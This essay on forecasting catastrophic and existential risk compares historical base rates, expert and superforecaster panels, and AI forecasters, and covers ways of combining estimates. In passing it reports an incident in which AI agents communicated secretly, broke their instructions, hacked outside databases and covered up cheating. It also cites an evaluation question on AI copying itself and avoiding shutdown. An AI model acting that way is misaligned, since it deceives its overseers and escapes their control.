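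The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. Experts put the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 at 62 per cent, superforecasters at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, so their low estimates of extinction risk in 2022 do not reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

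Steinhardt's historical rate of 0.002 a year for events of this size is a useful comparison for the panel's figures on catastrophes from any cause.

| Source | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's historical rate | 5% | 14% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 4.2% | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | not shown | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | not shown | 9% |

The tournament and the panel recruited different people, so the fall from 20 to 10 per cent doesn't show that experts became less worried. The panel's total is close to the historical rate, but its members attribute a good part of it to AI, which played no role in past catastrophes. They must therefore think that wars, famines and natural epidemics have become less deadly. They may be right, as such catastrophes have been rarer since 1950.

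### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters, known as superforecasters, on standard questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It takes questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

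AI forecasting improved quickly. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public ranked second on ForecastBench in 2024, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI system came third. By August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first.

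The comparison with superforecasters is indirect, because the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), which predates the July result, also objects that many of the questions reward quick access to data and that, with so many AI systems entering, one could eventually pass the mark by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but these objections are reasonable.

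On market questions, AI systems may also be borrowing human judgement. *The copier line* analyses more than 400,000 AI forecasts on such questions and describes one model whose answers matched the market prices it had seen almost perfectly (0.994). Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. A model can do well by copying the market price when thousands of people are betting on the answer, but no price of comparable quality exists for human extinction.

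Telling the Future (2026), by a skilled forecaster who works with one of the companies building AI systems, says that these systems can now compete with the best human forecasters, a reversal of his view a year earlier. The systems can do a week's research in half an hour, so they can base nearly every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. They still sometimes make mistakes with probability or miss connections. Their greatest advantage is in finding and using records, which should help less with events that have no records.

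Agreement between forecasters can make a distant forecast look more reliable than it is. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. They answered 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster put it between 5 and 10. The outcome won't be known until 2040. All three may be right, but they may also have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

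### Risk estimates from AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a website that regularly collects probabilities of catastrophes from four leading language models and reports the median. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, which are higher than the expert panel's forecasts for dates from 2030 onwards.

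| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AI systems | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The four models' estimates differed considerably. Anthropic's Opus 5 put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 1.5 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5 per cent. The institute's main argument for taking the estimates seriously is that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, whose questions resolve much sooner. The website is still useful for noticing changes, because models can answer hundreds of questions whenever the news changes, which would exhaust a human panel.

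A much larger set of models gave more uniform answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The question set no date. The median answer was 10 per cent, and 90 per cent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

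The models' agreement is weak evidence, because they learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. About 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned experts, researchers, surveys or similar sources. Kauk considers it unlikely that the answers are independent judgements. The number of independent forecasters that a group is worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the size of the group and r is the correlation between its members' errors. If r were only 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent forecasters. Nobody knows the true value of r, but it is probably high.

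Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that simple copying would not obviously produce. The typical estimate rose from about 7 per cent for the cheapest models to 13 per cent for the most expensive. This might mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, or that companies train their cheap and expensive models differently. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates, but it increased their uncertainty and raised the upper end of their ranges.

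### Why short-range skill may not carry over

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether more accurate forecasters hold different views about existential risk. It divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero. A planner therefore can't use the forecasters' accuracy so far to choose between the experts' 6 per cent chance of extinction and the superforecasters' 1 per cent.

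This does not prove that short-range skill is irrelevant. There were only 38 questions, and several depended on the same trends. The participants were also similar in accuracy, so a real link could have been too weak to detect.

Forecasting very small probabilities may be a separate skill, and ordinary questions hardly test it. If forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance to each of a series of independent events, about 300 in a row would have to not happen before there was strong evidence that the forecasts were too high. Forecasters can also underestimate small probabilities just as badly without anyone noticing.

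The wording of a question can have a huge effect on estimates of very small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would have been less affected, because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the question. Nobody had tested this.

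Short-range forecasters also learn from feedback about a world that mostly stays the same. Those who expect little change will usually score best, and Tetlock and colleagues ask whether this leaves them more exposed to a sudden disaster. They suggest judging forecasts of catastrophe with a logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters far more severely for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. This would give forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss such events, but they would still lack feedback on them.

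More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. The results will show whether forecasters who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

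## How much weight should history and forecasts each get?

Planners often have a historical estimate and a judgemental forecast for the same danger, and the two can differ widely. For a hypothetical catastrophe, the record of similar events might suggest a 0.5 per cent chance per century, while a panel of forecasters who have studied the present situation gives 5 per cent. A planner can start from the historical estimate and decide how far the panel's evidence should move it, or average the two figures.

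### Starting from history

Under the first method, the historical estimate is the starting probability in Bayes' rule. In odds, 0.5 per cent is 1 to 199 and 5 per cent is 1 to 19, so the planner has to multiply by 199 ÷ 19, or about 10.5, to get from the first to the second. The panel's evidence about this case must therefore be about 10.5 times as likely if the catastrophe is going to happen as if it is not.

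The planner can now ask the forecasters what evidence supports their forecast. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of a little over 3 to 1, would be enough to justify it. If all their evidence combined gives a ratio of only 4 to 1, the planner should settle on about 2 per cent.

This method assumes that the past cases belong in the same class as the new one and that someone can judge how strong the new evidence is. Judging the evidence is difficult when nobody has seen the catastrophe happen, because nobody knows what usually comes before it.

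### Averaging the estimates

The ordinary average of the historical estimate, 0.5 per cent, and the forecast, 5 per cent, is 2.75 per cent. This is the right answer for a planner who thinks that one of the two figures is correct and that both are equally likely to be. The larger figure mostly determines the average, so if the historical estimate were a hundred times lower, at 0.005 per cent, the average would still be about 2.5 per cent.

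The alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds, known as log-odds. With equal weights, this amounts to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

√(1/199 × 1/19) ≈ 1/61

Odds of 1 to 61 are a probability of about 1.6 per cent. Low estimates have much more influence here. With a historical estimate of 0.005 per cent, the result would fall to 0.16 per cent, and an estimate of zero would make the result zero whatever the panel thought.

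Averaging log-odds is closely related to the first method. If w is the weight on the forecast, then

combined odds = historical odds × 10.5^w

The planner in effect starts from history and accepts only part of the panel's evidence. With equal weights, evidence worth 10.5 to 1 counts as √10.5 to 1, or about 3.2 to 1.

| Weight on the forecast | Ordinary average | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
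| 25% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.75% | 1.6% |
| 75% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters who follow Kahneman and Tversky's advice begin with a base rate. If the panel began with the same 0.5 per cent and then found evidence that multiplied the odds by 10.5, its 5 per cent forecast already includes the historical record. A planner who averages that forecast with the 0.5 per cent base rate counts the record twice and gets too low an estimate.

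If the panel began somewhere else, the planner can remove its starting odds and put the historical ones in their place:

combined odds = historical odds × (forecast odds ÷ panel's starting odds)

| Where the panel started | Strength of its evidence | Combined with a historical estimate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53 to 1 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 10.5 to 1 | 5% |
| 2% | 2.6 to 1 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 1 to 1 | 0.5% |

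The same forecast of 5 per cent could justify an estimate anywhere from 0.5 to 21 per cent, depending on the panel's starting point. A planner should still find out why the panel's starting point differs from their own before replacing it, because the panel may have chosen a better reference class.

A planner can also double-count the panel's own evidence. Suppose a second panel also starts from 0.5 per cent and arrives at 5 per cent. If the two panels found independent evidence, the planner should multiply 10.5 by 10.5, which raises the probability to about 36 per cent. If they read the same three reports, the probability stays at 5 per cent. Most published forecasts don't say where the forecaster started or what moved them, so a planner who combines them is partly guessing.

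### What should change the weights

More past cases make the historical estimate more precise. One event in 20,000 years gives a rate of 0.5 per cent per century, and so do 100 events in two million years. By Love's formula, the 95 per cent range is zero to 2 per cent for the single event and 0.4 to 0.6 per cent for the 100 events. If the true rate could easily be 2 per cent, the panel needs evidence of only 2.6 to 1 to reach 5 per cent. Past cases that share few causes with the new one should count for less, which widens the range again.

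History also deserves less weight if the causes have changed. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new technology has made the old rate irrelevant, in which case the panel's figure is the best available. The planner should therefore use 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.85 per cent. In this ordinary average, the weight on the panel's figure is the probability that the past is no longer a guide.

Evidence about a particular case can be very strong when people understand the mechanism. An astronomer who has tracked an asteroid's orbit can ignore the average rate of impacts. Arguments about an untested mechanism can't be nearly as strong, because people can find them convincing even when they are wrong. If one harmless technology in five would inspire an equally convincing argument for disaster, then hearing the argument multiplies the odds of disaster by at most five. An initial probability of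 0.5 per cent would rise to no more than 2.5 per cent.

Forecasters who have done well on similar questions deserve a larger w. Kahneman and Tversky's formula used ρ, the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, for the same purpose. Without a relevant record, the planner has to choose w by judgement.

The right weighting also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Tomorrow's weather forecast is a much better guide than the average for the date, but anyone planning a wedding two years ahead should use the average. Details of the present situation also become less useful as a forecast reaches further ahead. A long horizon therefore favours history, but only if the causes stay the same, and over a century they may change.

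| | Asteroid impact | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Thousands of small impacts | One war in which a country used nuclear weapons, and many crises | None that are close |
| Have the causes changed? | Hardly | Partly, as arsenals and alliances change | Yes |
| Is the mechanism understood? | Very well | Partly | Poorly |
| Forecasters' record | Hardly needed | Good on which countries get the bomb, untested on war | Too low on AI's abilities, untested on loss of control |

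For asteroids, history should get nearly all the weight until astronomers find an object on a collision course. For nuclear war, a sensible planner would start from the historical rate of about 1 per cent a year for any use of nuclear weapons in war and let forecasters adjust it as crises begin and end.

Forecasters can be useful here over short periods. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. As Molly Hickman recounts in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), the combined forecast was 34 per cent within a few days, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Over the same weeks, news outlets ran headlines predicting that Russia would not invade.

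For advanced AI, the historical estimate is so weak that forecasts get most of the weight, but that doesn't make them reliable. A planner should use a wide range for the risk and expect to revise it.

### MacAskill and Ord on the starting probability

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill applied the first method to a much larger claim. He defined the most influential century as the one when someone who cares about the very long-run future would most want extra resources to go into direct work. People who think AI will soon settle humanity's fate permanently, or that extinction risk is high now and will later fall, usually imply that this century is the most influential.

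MacAskill supposed that civilisation has a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. Even if the most influential century must come in the first tenth, the chance that it is ours is 1 in 100,000. Raising this to 1 in 10 would take evidence of roughly 10,000 to 1. He pointed out that a barely significant result in a medical trial provides evidence of about 3 to 1.

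MacAskill also doubted that any argument about our time could be so strong. People who lived through the Reformation or the world wars could have believed that everything depended on them. If even one ordinary century in a hundred seems that important to the people in it, the impression multiplies the odds by at most 100, which raises the probability to 1 in 1,000. After allowing for some unusual features of the present, such as very fast economic growth, he settled on a probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He described this range as made-up and unstable.

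Toby Ord replied in the comments that the conclusion depended mostly on the starting probability. Extinction and a permanent fixing of humanity's values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out later ones. Ord argued that the probability should therefore decline over time instead of being the same for every century. He used Laplace's rule as an illustration. Under the rule, the chance of such an event in the next century is about 1 in 2,000, because *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 2,000 centuries without one. Ord would rather count lives than years, which makes the chance about 1 in 20, because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

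| Starting probability | Evidence needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill) | 11,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 2,000 (Ord, counting centuries) | 220 to 1 |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, counting lives) | 2 to 1 |

MacAskill answered that Ord was instead estimating whether a decisive event will happen this century. He also thought Laplace's rule gave absurd results for claims like his own. It would have given the first person who ever lived a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person of all time, even if she expected billions of successors. The result also depends on whether the count begins with our species, farming or the Industrial Revolution.

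Ord said he would use the rule only where an early event prevents later ones, or where the size of the future population is very uncertain. He objected that MacAskill's method implied, before anyone looked at the evidence, that extinction in the next century was almost impossible. By the end, MacAskill agreed that earlier periods deserve more weight, though not as much as Ord gave them. Ord observed that if this is all they can agree on, neither can reach his strong conclusion from the starting probability alone.

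Ord's question is the more useful one for a planner. A 5 per cent chance of extinction this century would be worth reducing even if some later century turned out to be more influential. But his 1 in 20 covers any event that settles the long-run future, including good ones, so it is not an estimate of extinction risk. It is also a hundred times his first figure, only because he counted lives instead of centuries. Two careful philosophers can differ by a factor of 5,000 before considering any evidence about AI or pathogens, so a planner shouldn't settle the matter with an abstract starting probability.

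### Thorstad's demand for evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad also wants stronger evidence, specifically for the "time of perils" hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century, but will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and then stay low for a million years or longer. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to put existential risk first, because survival now would secure an enormous future. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that its supporters have not offered enough evidence to change that.

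Thorstad objects to the common reply that even a 1 per cent chance of such high stakes is enough. He argues that anyone can name a scenario with high stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Nobody gives this a 1 per cent chance just because it would be terrible. Most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, since so many contradict each other, so a figure of 1 per cent needs an argument.

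Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad quotes, replied in the comments that he had meant the 1 per cent only to illustrate a logical point. Thorstad had earlier called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive", and Chappell argues that an inconclusive case can still justify a probability high enough to matter. He also thinks the time of perils is far more credible than endless carols.

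Both points are sound, but neither settles how large the probability is. Thorstad is right that whoever proposes a figure should say what supports it, so the panel in the invented case should explain how it got evidence of 10.5 to 1. But only the first part of the time of perils hypothesis concerns the present level of risk. The other parts affect how much the distant future is worth, and a planner who cares about the eight billion people alive today can want to reduce a 5 per cent risk without accepting those parts.

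### Two readings of history

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows that both people who worry about AI and sceptics rely on history. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, who read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

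The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans spread across the continents. Both groups took an outside view but used different reference classes. The second class gives no clear base rate, since North America lost a far larger share of its big mammals than Africa did.

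Eight weeks of argument changed the two groups' estimates very little. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the discussion. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

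The organisers also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

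The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Each group gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450. A large part of the dispute is therefore about speed, so evidence on how quickly AI changes the world should count for more than further argument about whether it could ever be dangerous.

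Averaging is a poor way to settle a disagreement this wide, because the answer depends so much on the formula. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7 per cent, about a sixth as much. Some of the sceptics thought the exact figure hardly mattered. One wrote that the same policies were needed whether the chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

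The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so it can't show how stubborn experts are in general. The concerned participants came through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. But the sceptics' wish for real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour was reasonable, and events in 2026 have begun to test whether such demonstrations bring the two sides closer. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes an incident in which AI agents communicated secretly, broke their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. The article accepts that all this happened but finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. If people can interpret the same incident so differently, demonstrations may not bring the two sides together as quickly as the sceptics expected.

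### Are AI risk probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, would give forecasts of existential risk from AI no weight in government policy. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they reissued in October 2026, when "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, had become common in the news. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for existential risk from AI.

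Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no suitable reference class of past cases for forecasting existential risk from AI. Forecasters can't use animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way to forecast is to use a validated model. This works for asteroids, because scientists can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.

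The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scoring can't show whether that record deserves trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent and so exaggerates every danger less likely than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score and about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

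Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts overestimate existential risk from AI, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that an expert's hunch doesn't meet that standard.

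The preface to the reissue limits the objection to treating estimates of existential risk as if a tested method had produced them. It supports quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. It also does not accuse anyone of intending to mislead.

The point about scoring is correct for ordinary tournaments, which need the trillion forecasts because only one event in a hundred is rare enough to expose the difference. But if an organiser asked only about very remote events, a few hundred independent questions would expose a forecaster who kept answering 1 per cent. It would still be unclear whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

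Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests a partial way around this problem. AI forecasters now also predict smaller losses from AI, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and people will be able to observe whether these occur. He thinks smaller losses might be informative about larger ones. This would be true if both had the same causes, but a record of predicting fraud and accidents would reveal much less about forecasts of an AI takeover.

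Critics have focused most on what happens when a government has no explicit risk estimate. Hickman, who had worked on the study of concerned and sceptical forecasters before joining Metaculus, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are relying on estimates of their own. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. She adds that nuclear escalation also lacks a clear reference class, yet few people think governments should stop estimating its likelihood. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that decision-makers already rely on forecasts implicitly.

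Suppose, for example, that a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a disaster whose damage a government values at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 0.02 per cent. A government that rejects it has in effect judged the probability to be lower, unless it doubts that the rule would work or objects on other grounds, such as liberty. But the government may not need a precise figure. In the invented case, the historical estimate and the forecast are both far above 0.02 per cent, so their relative weight would not change this decision.

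The philosopher Carissa Véliz, for example, makes an implicit estimate of the risk from AI. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her view that predictions about AI catastrophe vary so much because "we are clueless", yet she also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. She may well be right, but someone completely clueless would have no reason to prefer those figures.

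Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem either. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander argues that "unlikely" could mean 5 per cent or 25 per cent, which might call for different policies. He accepts that a probability alone doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. For example, a person would give a 50 per cent chance of heads both for a coin they knew was fair and for one they knew was biased, if they didn't know which way. Readers can ask the forecaster how much evidence supports the figure.

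Officials misread numbers too, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimistic figure would be about a thousand times lower.

One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify it. This is a reasonable rule for legislation, but it determines who must provide the evidence and doesn't make the risk any smaller. It also gives little reason to oppose measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for research or preparing for emergencies.

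Planners who find a single number misleading could state a range instead. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness for AI and recommends separate measures of belief and plausibility. In its example, one side of a die definitely has a star and three others might. For a roll that shows a star, belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6. A planner could likewise report both what the evidence establishes and what it fails to rule out. This would be more honest than averaging 20 and 0.12 per cent, but two planners could still disagree about which end of the range to act on.

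### The same test for historical analogies

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past technologies and catastrophes can offer qualitative insights into AI. But their three objections also apply to analogies. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly because electricity did has chosen a reference class with one main case, and nobody has validated a model for applying that result to software. Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on only eight conflicts, none of which was about how a new technology would affect the world.

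The electricity comparison is useful because it yields predictions that people can check within a few years, about how quickly companies adopt AI and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse forecasts of that kind, so they are consistent in using the comparison to predict economic change. Their argument is weaker if they use it to conclude that the risk of catastrophe is too small to justify restrictions. That conclusion depends on the probability of catastrophe being low, and by their own standards an analogy can't establish that probability.

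The same is true of more general appeals to the past. An article in Breakthrough Journal argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. "Usually" implies a base rate, but the article supports it with its authors' experience of environmental debates. Alexander, who is far more worried about AI, also accepts that most technologies don't destroy the world. He then argues that AI, unlike a new way of cracking walnuts, is not a typical technology. He could be wrong about how dangerous AI is, but a long list of harmless inventions would show this only if AI resembled them in the ways that made them harmless.

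## How can history and forecasts be combined in an actual plan?

A government needs more than a sound probability to decide what to do about a danger and when to start. For these decisions, *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes that planners write several contrasting scenarios, pick out early signs of each, ask forecasters how likely those signs are, and revise the plan as the answers come in.

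### Scenarios and their early signs

Planners first used scenarios to make up for a lack of precedents. After the Second World War, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force had set up, tried to plan nuclear strategy with statistical methods that had worked in wartime battles. As Scoblic and Tetlock recount, their first model left out so much that it produced a plan to send ageing bombers with no bombs on board to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, turned instead to imagined crises and wars, which he hoped would give officials "ersatz experience".

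Later planners made the method more systematic. They often choose two important uncertainties, take the extremes of each, combine them into four futures, and ask what could have led to each one. In 2020 a RAND report described four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Officials can't prepare fully for all four, and the scenarios alone don't show which is most likely. Vivid stories can also mislead people into thinking that a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, although the second includes the first.

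Forecasters have the opposite difficulty, because they can only answer questions precise enough for someone to settle later. They can estimate the chance that a clash in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by a certain date, but not whether China will "threaten US interests" in the coming decades. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore use clusters of precise questions to judge which scenario is emerging. For the scenario of a triumphant China, they asked whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023.

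This formula connects a sign with a scenario:

P(scenario) = P(sign) × P(scenario if sign) + P(no sign) × P(scenario if no sign)

Suppose the triumphant scenario would be 40 per cent likely if China took the island and 25 per cent likely if it did not. If the chance of China taking the island rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the scenario's probability rises only from 26.5 to 28 per cent. Scoblic and Tetlock agree that one such change shouldn't settle a debate about strategy, though the US Navy would want to know about it. If all the forecasts in a cluster moved in the same direction, the government might want to reconsider its strategy.

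Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. The main advantage of forecasting these signs is that officials can act when one becomes more likely, without waiting for it to appear. Precise forecasting questions also make it harder for analysts to read their own expectations into the evidence.

But a good sign has to be much more likely in one scenario than in the others, and likely enough to be worth watching for. Growth above 10 per cent in China's economy in 2023 was very unlikely in all four scenarios, so the actual figure of about 5 per cent barely helps to distinguish between them.

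The forecasting journal Foresight published six commentaries on the proposal in 2021. Several commentators doubted that planners could combine the two methods under deep uncertainty, because they thought people can put numbers on risk but perhaps not on uncertainty. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) again argued for combining them because each method has strengths the other lacks. This is a fair answer for the signs, since people can score those forecasts within a few years. It is weaker for the link between the signs and the scenarios. Nobody can check the 40 and 25 per cent in the example until 2050, so the critics' doubts still apply to those figures.

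### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

RAND and Metaculus have turned the idea into a five-step method called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. To show how to break down a question, RAND uses the example of how NATO should position its forces in Poland.

The planners and the people who will use the results first agree on the topic, the period and the aim. In RAND's example, they decide to ask how likely Russia is to invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027.

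Most of the work comes in the second step. The planners write scenarios and break them down into drivers, which directly influence the outcome, and signals, which are events or measurements that show where a driver is heading. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) defines both terms. For instance, Russia's military strength could be a driver, and the time it needs to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends could be a signal. The planners turn the signals into forecasting questions and keep those with the most value of information, meaning those whose answers would most change their view or their decision. Case studies are especially useful at this stage, because historians who know how earlier invasions began can suggest drivers that the planners have missed.

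In the third step, the planners arrange the questions on a map that shows which driver each question belongs to and how important the question is. Forecasters then supply probabilities and reasons, and the planners use these to revise the scenarios. If a question resolves in a surprising way, the planners re-examine the assumptions behind it. Finally, they brief the policymakers and repeat the process with each of the organisation's planning cycles.

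In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied another method of finding informative questions to the debate about AI risk. They asked experts to draw simplified networks of possible events and to state how much each event would change the probability of the final outcome.

There is little evidence that any of this improves decisions. Scoblic and Tetlock mention that forecasters complain about the lack of consistent evidence for the benefits of scenario planning. Forecasting has a better record. In a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30 per cent better than CIA analysts who could see classified information. But good forecasts help only if somebody uses them, and policymakers may not. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, from fp21, a group that wants to reform how the United States makes foreign policy, cites a study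 of two government forecasting efforts which found that policymakers had essentially ignored the results.

Integrated Strategic Forecasting is too new to have much of a record. Mint's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that in 2026 The Economist asked RAND to try an AI system built on the method. Without the usual human checks, the system estimated a 20 per cent chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. One forecast can't show whether the method works. An official at the United Nations Development Programme told the magazine that his team found three other conflict models useful once fighting had begun, but that all models seemed unreliable at predicting new conflicts. He also worried that a forecast of unrest might lead a government to crack down on its people.

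RAND could learn more by giving forecasts to some planning teams, chosen at random, and comparing their decisions with those of the other teams.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A planner comparing two policies might ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Such forecasts can make a helpful policy look harmful, because governments often adopt policies in response to growing danger. Forecasters may then expect more disasters with the policy than without it, even if the policy reduces the risk.

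In this invented example, a safety law halves the risk of disaster whether the danger is high or low. Of 1,000 possible futures, 200 have high danger, and governments are much more likely to pass the law in those 200.

| | Disasters with the law | Disasters without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is high | 16 in 160 futures (10%) | 8 in 40 futures (20%) |
| Danger is low | 1 in 100 futures (1%) | 14 in 700 futures (2%) |
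| All futures | 17 in 260 (6.5%) | 22 in 740 (3.0%) |

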